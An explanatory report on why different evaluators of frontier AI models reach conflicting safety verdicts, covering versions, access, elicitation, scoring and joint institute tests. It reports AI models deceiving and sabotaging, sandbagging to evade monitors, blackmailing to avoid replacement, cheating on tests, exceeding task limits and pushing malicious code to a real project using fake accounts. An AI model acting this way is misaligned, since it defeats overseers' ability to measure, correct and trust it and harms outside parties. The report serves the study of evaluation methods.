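# Reconciling conflicting safety verdicts from several evaluators of one AI model

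## Who tests a frontier model and what a safety verdict contains

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, such as OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude. Several organizations may test a model around the time of its release. They check whether it could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network, whether its protections hold under attack, and whether it misbehaves without being told to. Each organization that does this work is an evaluator, and its conclusion is a safety verdict, which can range from a single measured score to advice to hold back the release.

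Evaluators of the same model sometimes disagree. One finds a dangerous ability that another looked for and missed, or both find it and differ over whether it matters. Whoever must act on the verdicts then risks clearing an unsafe model (a missed danger) or flagging a safe one (a false alarm). Statisticians, drug regulators and intelligence agencies have handled such conflicts for decades. Organised safety testing of frontier models is much newer, and the British government set up its testing institute only in November 2023. Much of the difficulty in reconciling verdicts lies in working out what the evaluators disagree about.

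### The evaluators

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a taxpayer-funded directorate of the government's science and technology department. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, AISI asks for access to both the version of a model meant for the public and a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests. It also wants to be able to switch off safeguards, train the model further, and see the developer's own test results.

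Developers decide what AISI gets to test, because it has no legal power to compel access, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. They report that in September 2026 the White House asked the leading laboratories to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days. Anthropic also kept Claude Mythos 5.1 out of AISI's pre-release testing, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, although AISI had tested its predecessor, Mythos 5.

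The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the Commerce Department and also publicly funded. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI models with safeguards reduced or removed, and their agreements allow testing in classified settings.

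A publicly funded evaluator is independent of developers but still depends on its government. By October 2026 CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and the administration planned to move three of its senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A month later the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

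Outside organisations also test frontier models. METR, a nonprofit, measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own and assesses the resulting risks. Apollo Research looks for deception and for scheming, the covert pursuit of aims that the developer did not intend. Others specialise in biology or in breaking safeguards. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, according to its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, but companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and tokens, the units in which developers meter model use. METR lists 15 evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026, 12 of them produced in partnership with a developer. The three it produced alone all cover Chinese models, from DeepSeek and the Qwen family, whose weights anyone can download.

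The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that compared eight developers in late 2025, found that Google DeepMind pays its outside testers and does not name them. Google DeepMind's own staff then rate the severity of what the testers find and write the reports. For OpenAI's GPT-5, the longest unbroken access that any outside evaluator had before release was two to three weeks, and at least one evaluator had a model without refusal training. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the longest access was three to five weeks, but testers could only prompt the model, with its filters off. An evaluator that takes no money from a developer still depends on the developer's consent to test an unreleased model. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators amid doubts about the field's independence.

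Developers' internal teams see the most and have the plainest conflict of interest, since their employer earns money from the release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) (a system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a model) describes how the company had the new model write a new final reply to past ChatGPT conversations, to forecast how it would behave with real users. The company also used more than 700,000 hours of GPU computing to search automatically for ways around its safeguards. An outside evaluator could repeat the forecast only if OpenAI shared its users' conversations.

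### Capability, safeguards and propensity

A capability test measures what a model can do when someone tries hard to make it succeed. Evaluators prefer to run it with the protections off, because refusals would hide the ability. The AI Security Institute describes several methods. The one that takes the fewest resources is a bank of questions, with a second AI model grading the answers. In "capture the flag" exercises, the model must find a marker hidden in a target computer system. Experts also probe the model by hand, and uplift studies compare how well people perform a task with the model and with ordinary tools such as internet search.

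A safeguard test leaves protections in place and attacks them. These protections include refusal training, input and output filters, and user monitoring. The usual attack is a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around the model's refusals. A successful jailbreak means more when the evaluator has left more protections on. OpenAI ran its jailbreak benchmark for GPT-5.6 without its full production safeguards, so an attack that worked in that test got past the refusal training, but a filter might still have blocked it in production.

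Propensity tests measure what a model tends to do unprompted. The evaluator sets an ordinary or mildly tempting task and watches for behaviour nobody asked for. When AISI gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tasks with explicit limits, the model exceeded them in a minority of cases, including through simulated supply-chain attacks, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*. In Anthropic's own test, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs, against roughly 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic cautioned that the test does not predict real-world behaviour, eWeek reported.

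Safety verdicts can differ without conflicting, because they may answer different questions. A model may be able to plan a network intrusion but refuse nearly every request for one and seldom misbehave unprompted. If one evaluator reports the ability and another reports the refusals, they don't disagree, even if one headline reads "dangerous" and the other "safe".

### Why a success counts for more than a failure

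In AISI's tests, GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step break-in to a corporate network, in 2 of 10 attempts. It did not complete Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The two successes show that GPT-5.5 can do the corporate task under those conditions, despite the eight failures. The failure on Cooling Tower is much weaker evidence that the model cannot do that task.

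Suppose a model has probability p of succeeding on any one attempt under a given set-up. A single success means that p is above zero. If n independent attempts all fail, every value of p up to 1 − 0.05^(1/n) is compatible with the result at the 95% confidence level. Ten straight failures are therefore compatible with a success rate as high as 26%, and a hundred with one as high as 3%. A 3% success rate might be enough for an attacker who can retry easily.

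The bigger problem is that p depends on the set-up as well as the model. Evaluators use the word elicitation for the prompting, tools, computing budget and expert effort that bring out what a model can do. If the elicitation is poor, even a thousand failed attempts don't show that the model lacks a capability. The AI Security Institute concedes that it has "a long way to go" before it could claim to get as much out of a model as a well-motivated attacker could. A model may also fail on purpose. The Futurum Group noted that, under adversarial testing, GPT-6 Astra could strategically underperform in ways that got past monitors built to catch this.

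A success can also mislead. The grader may have marked a wrong answer right, or the evaluator may have inflated the score by tuning its prompts on the same tasks it used for scoring. AISI keeps separate tasks for tuning and testing to avoid the second problem. A success proves a capability only if the test was sound. An evaluator that doubts another's success has to look for a flaw in the test, because its own failure to reproduce the result is weak evidence against it.

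The same logic applies to safeguards, since one working jailbreak shows that a safeguard can fail. But that proof can go out of date. OpenAI says it reproduces reported jailbreaks, fixes them and tests again, so an attack that worked on an earlier version may not work on the one released to the public.

Propensity fits the pattern least well. One bad act shows that the model will sometimes behave that way, but a release decision usually depends on how often it does, and estimating that rate takes many trials under realistic conditions. Clean runs are weak evidence here too. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. It told readers to weigh that absence together with its findings on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that notices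 the test may behave better than it otherwise would.

### The five layers of a verdict

"Safe to release" packs together several claims, and each can be wrong while the others are right. There are five:

1. The version tested: which checkpoint (one saved version of a model during or after training), and with which safeguards on.
2. The measured result, such as two completed attacks in ten attempts.
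3. The explanation of that result. A low score could come from a real limit on the model's skill, from a broken tool, or from a model holding back.
4. The comparison with a threshold, a level of capability or risk, set in advance, at which a developer or a rule requires stronger protection or no release.
5. The advice on release: go ahead, go ahead with restrictions, delay, or withhold.

Suppose two evaluators test the same checkpoint of a hypothetical model, Heron, on the same simulated break-in, and each records 3 successes in 20 attempts. Evaluator A reads the logs, sees that most of the failed runs stopped when a file-reading tool timed out, and concludes that an attacker with better tools would succeed far more often. Evaluator B attributes the same failures to Heron losing track of its plan. If the threshold is "can carry out the attack reliably", A will say that Heron reaches it and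 B will say that it does not. Another 20 runs of the same kind would not resolve the disagreement, but repairing the tool and repeating the test probably would. Both evaluators might still advise release with extra monitoring, so someone who read only their advice would not know that they disagreed.

The asymmetry between successes and failures matters most when an evaluator judges whether a model has reached a capability threshold. The evaluator can point to things the model did to argue that it has, but must rely on things the model did not do to argue that it hasn't. In September 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Fable 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesise a known chemical or biological weapon, a level it calls CB-1. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model fell short of CB-2, the level at which a model could stand in for the rare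 experts needed to develop novel weapons. Nearly any finding that a model is below a threshold should carry a similar hedge.

### What the public sees

The GPT-5.6 card covers all five layers, though unevenly. It names three versions, Sol, Terra and Luna, and warns that scores for older models come from recent snapshots and may differ from those in earlier cards. Results fill most of its pages. On thresholds, OpenAI treats all three models as "High" in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and places them below "High" in AI self-improvement. In cybersecurity it places them below "Critical", its top level, again arguing from failed attempts: Sol and Terra could not carry out autonomous end-to-end attacks on hardened targets. The release decision is to deploy with safeguards fitted to each model.

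One small finding in the card illustrates every layer. OpenAI forecast that Sol would produce disallowed sexual content at a rate of 0.07%, up from 0.05% for GPT-5.5. The increase was statistically significant at the 10% level. OpenAI said that the absolute rate was low and met its safety bar, and that the result did not materially change the model's overall risk. OpenAI ran the test on many categories without correcting for the number of comparisons, which makes a chance finding more likely, and the passage gives no figure for the safety bar.

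All of that is the developer's own verdict, and outside evaluators get far less room. According to the card's table of contents, OpenAI's capability assessment runs for more than 30 pages, while three sections on AISI's work and one on Apollo's take about a page each. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, similarly includes AISI's cyber testing alongside five capability evaluations that Anthropic reports. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI had the final say over which parts of an evaluator's report went into the GPT-5 card, although METR published its report in full. Several developers share many further details with national institutes and other specific organisations, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025). A government evaluator may therefore base its verdict on evidence that no outside reader can check.

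An outside evaluator's own advice on release is the part of a safety verdict that the public sees least, and sometimes the evaluator may not give any. The AI Security Institute considers the science too young for independent tests to certify a system as safe, and presents its work as a check on developers' claims and as feedback that helps them improve. Public disagreement is therefore most likely over measured results. If an institute privately thinks a developer has misjudged a threshold, that disagreement may never become public. In the United States, the public could not see the ground rules for testing either, because the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had still not released it the following month, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

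## How test conditions produce different results for one model

Two careful evaluators can test what they both call the same model and get very different scores. Usually one of four things explains the gap: they tested different versions, the developer gave them different access, one put more effort into elicitation, or they scored similar performance differently. A reader comparing the reports should check these in that order, because if the versions differ, careful prompting and grading won't make the scores comparable.

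### The version tested

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it also published advice from an outside evaluator, Apollo Research, not to deploy the model. Apollo had tested an early snapshot for sabotage and deception under contract to Anthropic, whose *System Card* (2025) reproduces Apollo's summary.

Apollo found that the snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied. The snapshot sometimes kept up a deception when Apollo asked follow-up questions. In a few runs it tried to write self-propagating worms, fabricated legal documents, or left hidden notes for future copies of itself, all to undermine its developers' intentions. It could also underperform on purpose when it found out during a test that a high score would lead to its withdrawal. Apollo found the snapshot worse than two earlier Claude models at sabotaging other AI models,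 and thought it not capable enough to cause a catastrophe while scheming. But when deception was useful to it, the snapshot schemed and deceived at such high rates that Apollo advised against deploying it "either internally or externally".

Anthropic did not dispute Apollo's findings, and its own staff had seen much the same behaviour in the same snapshot. They attributed it largely, though not entirely, to a defect that made the snapshot far too willing to obey harmful system prompts (system prompts are the standing instructions a developer gives a model before a user's first message). Most of Apollo's tests used system prompts telling the model to pursue some goal "at any cost", and none used an ordinary request for a helpful and harmless assistant. Anthropic added that artificial details, such as a company called "SocialMedia Co.", made the absolute level of risk hard to judge, but it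 still found the increase over its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, highly concerning.

In one of Anthropic's own tests, the system prompt told the model to run a medical advice app and help sell sham medical products. Early snapshots of Opus 4 complied almost every time. Before release, Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally left out of training the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. It restored the dataset and made several other changes to training, since it did not think the omission was the sole cause. The final Opus 4 complied about as rarely as earlier Claude models.

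That check did not include Apollo's tests, and Anthropic acknowledged that it had no results from them for the final model. Based on similar scenarios in its own automated audit, Anthropic believed that the final model would behave roughly like other deployed models in Apollo's tests. That is plausible, given how much the sham-medicine result changed, but another of Anthropic's tests gives some reason for doubt. In a scenario where the final Opus 4 could avoid replacement only by blackmailing an engineer, the model chose blackmail in 84% of runs, even when the replacement shared its values. Earlier models blackmailed less often. Because this was not Apollo's scenario, the result does not show what Apollo would have found, but rerunning Apollo's tests on the final model would have been worthwhile.

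Apollo's "do not deploy" recommendation and Anthropic's decision to deploy concerned two different sets of weights, so both could be right. Apollo did not advise against releasing the version of Claude Opus 4 that the public uses, but the evidence does not show that Anthropic fixed everything Apollo found.

Snapshots of one model can also differ in their capabilities. Anthropic found that some snapshots of its new models did better on tests of biological, chemical and nuclear knowledge, and others on hacking or autonomous work. To be cautious, it collected the scores from all snapshots for its internal decision on safeguards. But the public card mostly gives results for the final model. The internal and public documents could therefore give different scores for the same test, even though the same company ran it.

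Differences in version are easy to spot if evaluators disclose what they tested. Phrases such as "early snapshot" indicate a difference, and dates can too, because a developer may keep training a model after an outside evaluator has finished. If a report applies an old result to a new version, as Anthropic's did, it helps to check whether anyone repeated the test. In its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR states plainly that it received the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual guardrails.

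### Access

Two evaluators testing the same checkpoint can see different behaviour if only one has the filters switched on. When Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 4 would help with malicious coding tasks, the model scored 88% for safety without the company's added defences and close to 100% with them. An evaluator who tested only the bare model would report a weakness that almost disappears in the finished product. The lower score matters more if an attacker might get around the filters.

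An average across many kinds of requests can hide the effect of a filter aimed at one kind. On a broad set of plainly harmful requests, Opus 4 gave a harmless response 98.43% of the time, and Anthropic's new safeguards raised that only to 98.76%. Anthropic had aimed the safeguards chiefly at biological risk, and on the biology prompts they blocked every harmful response.

Even a helpful-only model does not remove every obstacle to measuring capability. Anthropic asked a helpful-only version of Opus 4 for detailed instructions on synthesising influenza. In about 2% of the transcripts that included extended reasoning, the model planned to give a less detailed answer to avoid doing harm. Anthropic noticed this because it could read the reasoning. An evaluator who saw only the answers would have had slightly weak answers and no explanation for them.

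Current models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and developers decide who may read it. AISI could read all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. In one test, AISI placed Sol in the middle of a research task in which sabotage had already begun. According to OpenAI, Sol actively continued the sabotage in about 1% of runs, and in 76% of those it reasoned about the sabotage privately without mentioning it to the user. An evaluator who could read only the user-facing messages would have seen no admission in those runs and would have had to detect the sabotage from the work itself. AISI also found that automated monitors that saw only Sol's actions were much less reliable than those that could read its reasoning.

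Unequal access can distort a comparison within a single report. AISI did not have the full reasoning of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, so it may have missed cases of continued sabotage in these older models that it would have caught in Sol. The reported rates, about 1% of runs for GPT-5.5 and about 2% for GPT-5.4, suggest that the models have changed little or improved slightly, but the true rates for the older models may be higher. OpenAI's card includes this warning, which should also accompany the percentages in any chart.

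Results also depend on how much time evaluators have. Outside evaluators had a few weeks with GPT-5 before its release, which limited how many prompts and attacks they could try. Anthropic had experts from the consultancy Deloitte spend three days probing Claude 3.7 Sonnet for help with biological weapons. The experts concluded that the model still made critical errors that would have prevented real-world success. An attacker with three months might learn to work around some of those errors.

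A good report states which safeguards were on, whether the evaluator saw the model's raw reasoning, a summary of it, or neither, and how long the work took. If the report leaves this out, transcripts of the failed attempts may help. If some of those failures were refusals, the score partly measures safeguards, even if the evaluator presents it as a measure of capability.

### Elicitation

Anthropic's card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet reports two results that would seem contradictory if they came from separate evaluators. The model solved none of four capture-the-flag challenges that involved breaking into networks, even with 30 attempts at each. Anthropic also tested the model with Incalmo, software that handles the low-level steps of an attack so that the model can work on the overall plan. With this help, the model extracted all the target data in two of three large simulated networks, with only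 five attempts at each. The tasks were different, so this is not a controlled comparison, and Anthropic cautioned that the software did not yet work outside these scenarios. Even so, a reader's view of the model's ability to attack networks would depend heavily on which result they saw.

The number of attempts an evaluator allows can change a model's result. If a model succeeds on each attempt with probability p, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that succeeds one time in ten has a 65% chance of solving a task within ten attempts and a 96% chance within thirty. Evaluators call the chance of success in a single attempt pass@1, and the chance of at least one success in thirty attempts pass@30.

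Anthropic used both kinds of rule for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In one test, the model had to write a program that finds near-duplicate entries in a file. It scored above the cutoff score in 4 of 30 trials (13%), below Anthropic's threshold of 20%. In most of its cybersecurity tests, however, Anthropic counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 30 attempts, and by that rule the model would have passed the near-duplicate test.

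Zach Stein-Perlman gives a starker example in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025). Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability. It later recalculated the score to allow the model several attempts and got about 0.72.

Which rule is better depends on the danger. A hacker can usually tell at once whether an exploit worked and can easily try again, so it is realistic to count any success in many attempts. Someone following instructions for growing a pathogen may need weeks to find out that the instructions were wrong, so the success rate of a single attempt is more informative.

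Stein-Perlman argues more broadly that developers put too little effort into elicitation and therefore underestimate their models. In his most extreme example, other researchers repeated some of Meta's cybersecurity tests with better elicitation, and the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. He thought Meta's low scores could not have shown that its model was safe, though he did not think the model was dangerous. He calls his examples cherry-picked, so they show that large gaps occur but give little indication of how common they are.

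Differences of this kind can make even a published test's results hard to compare across evaluators. RE-Bench, which METR created, consists of seven research-engineering environments, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench*. Anthropic ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet on a modified version of four of them and reported an average of 0.2386, on a scale where 0 matches a reference solution that the model starts with and 1 matches a human expert. It warned that differences in its internal infrastructure made its scores "not directly comparable" to METR's, but did not describe those differences or estimate their effect on the scores. The newer Claude Opus 4.6 scores 0.97 in METR's run logs, as compiled by the Stanford lab, but those logs record only success or failure, so this score is not on the same scale as Anthropic's.

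Readers can find differences in elicitation by checking which tools the model had, how many attempts it got, how many tokens or hours each attempt allowed, and whether anyone refined the prompts after reading failed runs. A change in a benchmark's name can also indicate a difference. For example, OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 on PostTrainBench Lite, a cut-down version of a benchmark that measures a model's ability to train other models. The Lite version allows five hours per task and the original allows ten, so their scores are not comparable.

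OpenAI also reports some of its GPT-5.6 results as curves showing how performance changes with the amount of reasoning the model does. If an outside evaluator's single score falls on such a curve, the two results probably agree, and the evaluator tested with a different amount of reasoning. If two scores still differ after accounting for reasoning, and neither test was flawed, the higher score is usually the better guide to what the model can do.

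### Scoring

Evaluators can agree on everything the model did in every run and still disagree about the result if they score the runs differently. For example, in its June 2026 test of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR scored the same data in three ways and published all three results.

METR wanted to measure Sol's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. To estimate it, METR times people on a set of software tasks, fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. A model with a ten-hour time horizon has even odds of completing a task that would take a person ten hours, though the model itself may not work for that long.

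METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any public model it had run with the same agent software. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the contents of the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR then had to decide how to count the runs in which Sol cheated.

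| How METR treated cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none given |
| Dropped from the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, though only the rule changed. Each rule has a flaw. Counting cheating as failure underrates a model that could have solved the task honestly if there had been no shortcut. Counting it as success gives credit for work the model did not do, although finding the exploit also took some skill. Dropping the runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most useful for measuring a strong model, which is why the upper limit reached 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

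An interval of 5 to 40 hours reflects uncertainty from a limited number of tasks and runs, on the assumption that cheating counts as failure. It does not include doubt about whether that assumption is right. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement and noted that anything beyond 270 hours is well outside the range its tasks can measure reliably.

METR and OpenAI still reached compatible conclusions. OpenAI placed Sol below High for AI self-improvement. METR concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and development, and that it did not meet the higher threshold, Critical. If OpenAI is right, METR must be right as well, since a model below High is also below Critical. But METR could be right even if OpenAI is wrong, because a model can reach High without reaching Critical.

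Their agreement is also weaker evidence than agreement between two separate investigations. METR had no usable time horizon, so it relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. If those scores were too low, both conclusions could be wrong. OpenAI also had to review and approve METR's report before publication, although METR said it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

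In its July 2026 system card summary of METR's work, OpenAI mentions the unusual rate of cheating and says that METR did not consider the time horizon robust, but leaves out the three estimates. Someone who read only the card would know that scoring had caused a problem, but not how large it was.

Evaluators may also disagree about how much a model cheats. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, Sol attempted to cheat in 12% of samples and GPT-5.5 in 15%. A reader of METR's report would conclude that cheating had reached a new high, while a reader of AISI's figures would conclude that it had fallen slightly. These conclusions can both be true because AISI set hacking tasks and METR set software tasks. METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions also affect how often a model cheats. If AISI relied partly on the models' reasoning to detect cheating, it could detect cheating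 more easily in Sol than in GPT-5.5, and the real improvement may be larger than the measured one.

The rule matters much less when cheating is rare. In March 2026, Anthropic improved its method for detecting unintended solutions on BrowseComp, a test of web research, and found nine it had missed. It marked them wrong and lowered the top single-agent score in the Claude Sonnet 4.6 card from 74.72% to 74.01%, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). The February and March versions of the card therefore give different official scores for the same model on the same test, for a harmless reason.

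A reader can find differences in scoring by comparing how each evaluator defined success and how it handled runs that crashed, runs in which the model cheated, and runs that could not be classified. If an evaluator reports how many runs of each kind there were, the reader can recalculate its result under the other evaluator's rule and see whether the disagreement goes away.

### Three joint tests by government institutes

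Most public disagreements have several of these causes at once, and an outsider cannot separate them. A network of government AI institutes came closer to separating them in three joint exercises. Its members tested the same models, mostly ones with public weights, so version and access were largely the same for everyone. The remaining differences were mainly in elicitation and scoring.

In the first exercise, in autumn 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) chose easy public benchmarks because it wanted to study the testing process and had little interest in the scores. One was GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the Americans and Singaporeans used the same eight examples.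 The model scored 96.4% in the American test, 94.8% in the British and 89.9% in the Singaporean. The American and British margins of error were about half a point, so chance can hardly explain the 6.5-point gap between the American and Singaporean scores.

The institutes exchanged code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to two settings: how the software extracted the final answer from the model's text, and how many tokens the model could use for reasoning. Faulty extraction can cause the software to mark a correct answer wrong, and a low token limit can cut the model off before it reaches an answer. After the institutes corrected the code, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. They found the cause only because they could read each other's logs, since it could not be seen in the original percentages.

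On SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes questions with no answer in the text, the British institute gave the model an F1 score of 73.3, the Singaporean 77.5 and the American 82.7. F1 combines the share of the model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers it finds. The British and Singaporean teams had given basic instructions, while the Americans had asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time on detailed prompts. Nobody had made an error, so debugging could not close the gap. If a rule had set a threshold of 80, only the American institute would have reported that the model reached it. The network suggested reporting the spread of scores across prompting strategies, which describes the model better than any single score.

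The network's first finding was that "small methodological differences can have a large impact". It listed many more possible sources of variation than the exercise could test, including the hardware, the randomness of the model's output and the numerical precision at which the model runs. Because precision can differ, two institutes using the same public weights may not be running exactly the same model.

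In the second exercise, in February 2025, members translated questions about privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, and Singapore put them to two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. An AI model graded the responses, and each member then had people review the grades in the languages it knew. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025) reports that the automated grades looked fairly similar across languages, but the human reviewers found discrepancies, especially in languages with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. The automated grades may therefore have made the models' safeguards look more uniform than they were. The fuller account, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), has separate chapters on nine of the languages.

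In this exercise, members also ran a set of hacking tests on Mistral Large. They agreed on the prompts beforehand and spent less time afterwards working out why results differed. They found it harder to agree on grading. Even within one language and with detailed guides, reviewers interpreted the same response differently, and the network called for more precise grading criteria. Each language had only one run and some had few reviewers, so the exercise is better evidence that graders make mistakes than of how often they make them.

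The third and largest exercise tested agents, which are models that plan and use tools to carry out a task. Members from the UK, Australia and the EU ran two open-source models on hacking challenges, changing one setting at a time from a common starting point. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that several changes made little difference this time. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens per attempt produced almost no extra successes. Removing one tool or changing one prompt had no significant effect on overall success. Increasing the randomness of the output made one model less accurate and left the other almost unchanged.

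These results qualify the first exercise's warning. Small differences in method can matter greatly, but many do not, and an evaluator may not know in advance which will. The exercise covered only two models and had limited statistical power. UK AISI adds that a token limit that barely affected these models might hold back a stronger one. It also found that the agents ran into bugs in the test machines on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. The tasks could still be solved another way, but the bugs may have lowered the scores.

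The other half of the exercise, which Singapore led, tested whether agents would commit fraud or leak sensitive information, and whether AI models could grade them reliably (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*). Two agents attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly malicious, some were innocent but led the agent to a file containing a malicious instruction, and some were innocent but easy to handle unsafely. Human annotators and two other AI models judged the same runs for safety.

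One AI grader disagreed with the human annotators on about 23% of runs and the other on about 28%. In individual languages, the rates ranged from 15% to 41%. If humans pass 40% of an agent's runs and an AI grader disagrees with them on 23% of all runs, the grader's pass rate could be anywhere from 17% to 63%, depending on the direction of its errors. The AI graders were more lenient than the humans in most languages, which makes them more likely to miss danger, but both were stricter in Mandarin Chinese.

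The transcripts show how the AI graders went wrong. They classified a task telling the agent to move money out of stolen accounts as benign, though the annotators recognised it as malicious. In other runs, an agent started on a harmful request and then stopped to ask a question. The annotators failed it for starting, while some AI graders passed it because it had not finished. One grader noted that an agent had begun the task but still labelled the outcome an "outright refusal".

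An agent failed a task if it refused an innocent request or, on some innocent tasks, if it could not work its tools. In English, the agents failed to carry out about 30% of innocent tasks. A pass rate of 40% therefore does not mean that an agent did something dangerous the other 60% of the time. Each agent ran the 156 tasks once in each language, so a difference of two percentage points in the pass rate is about three tasks.

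The human annotators also sometimes disagreed with each other. Some marked every run pass or fail, while others more readily marked a hard case "not applicable", which removed it from the calculation. Seah and colleagues mention an agent that sends personal data to a doctor without anonymizing it. One annotator might see a leak and another an ordinary part of getting medical help, even though both read the same transcript.

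## How the same behaviour supports different conclusions

Organisations, like annotators, can disagree about the same transcripts. On 23 October 2026 AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses of how Claude Mythos 5 had behaved in AISI's cybersecurity tests that July. The two organisations agree on what the model did, and both call it a failure of alignment, meaning that the model did not reliably act as intended or respect its limits. They disagree about a later result, in which newer Claude models behaved much better in simulations of such incidents. It is unclear how much of that improvement would carry over to the real world.

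### The incident and its denominators

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises on simulated networks. In the most serious run, Mythos 5 failed to solve the exercise by permitted means, then submitted malicious code to a real, unrelated open-source project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of the exercise with seven models and reports unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in 10 of them, or 8%. This overall rate depends on how many runs AISI gave each model. Nine of the 10 runs were among the 43 with Mythos 5, a rate of 21%. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also uses this figure. The tenth was one of 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol.

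That leaves 44 clean runs for the other five models, or about nine each. Nine clean runs are compatible with a true rate as high as 28%, so the counts alone can't show that any of those five is safer than Mythos 5.

The 43 runs were not fully independent. One agent left public messages explaining how to reuse the accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. AISI counted 19 separate actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5, but most were part of one sustained effort by one agent.

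*Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026) describes a different set of 10 runs with Mythos 5, in which faulty instructions put the network needed for the intended solution off limits. The model tried to attack that network anyway in 7 of them. The faulty instructions explain only part of the misconduct, since some agents overstepped even when they had everything they needed to solve the exercise properly.

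None of these rates applies to the public product. AISI deliberately left internet access on and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity, so the model did not have to break out of anything.

### Two investigations

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes AISI's analysis. AISI resumed the most serious run from the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. Long runs exceed the amount of text a model can handle at once, so the software periodically replaces the history with a summary. AISI edited that summary to add as many as 16 clarifications, such as that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. It then let the model continue for up to 50 turns while a second AI model simulated the outside world. AISI ran each tested model 225 times, with 25 runs at each of nine levels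 of clarification.

The team also asked the models direct questions from the same starting points. With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it kept attacking, and even with all 16 clarifications it did so in every sample. After the team added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

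UK AISI then ran eight models through 100 simulated challenges, an evaluation it had already used on a new OpenAI model, as described in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026).

Anthropic studied the same serious run and the eight others in which Mythos 5 had overstepped. It also had a simulation from September, when it assessed four similar incidents in its own testing. The simulated challenge could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope, and its design also covered the conduct AISI had reported.

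| | AISI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Real transcripts | The most serious run, in depth | The same run and eight others |
| Knowledge of how Anthropic trained the models | Little | Full |
| Simulated challenges | 100 scenarios, two to five runs of each per model | One type of impossible challenge, 150 runs |
| Models in those challenges | Eight, from Anthropic and OpenAI | Eight, all Anthropic's |
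| What counted as bad | Trying to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Any severely harmful action |
| Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% |
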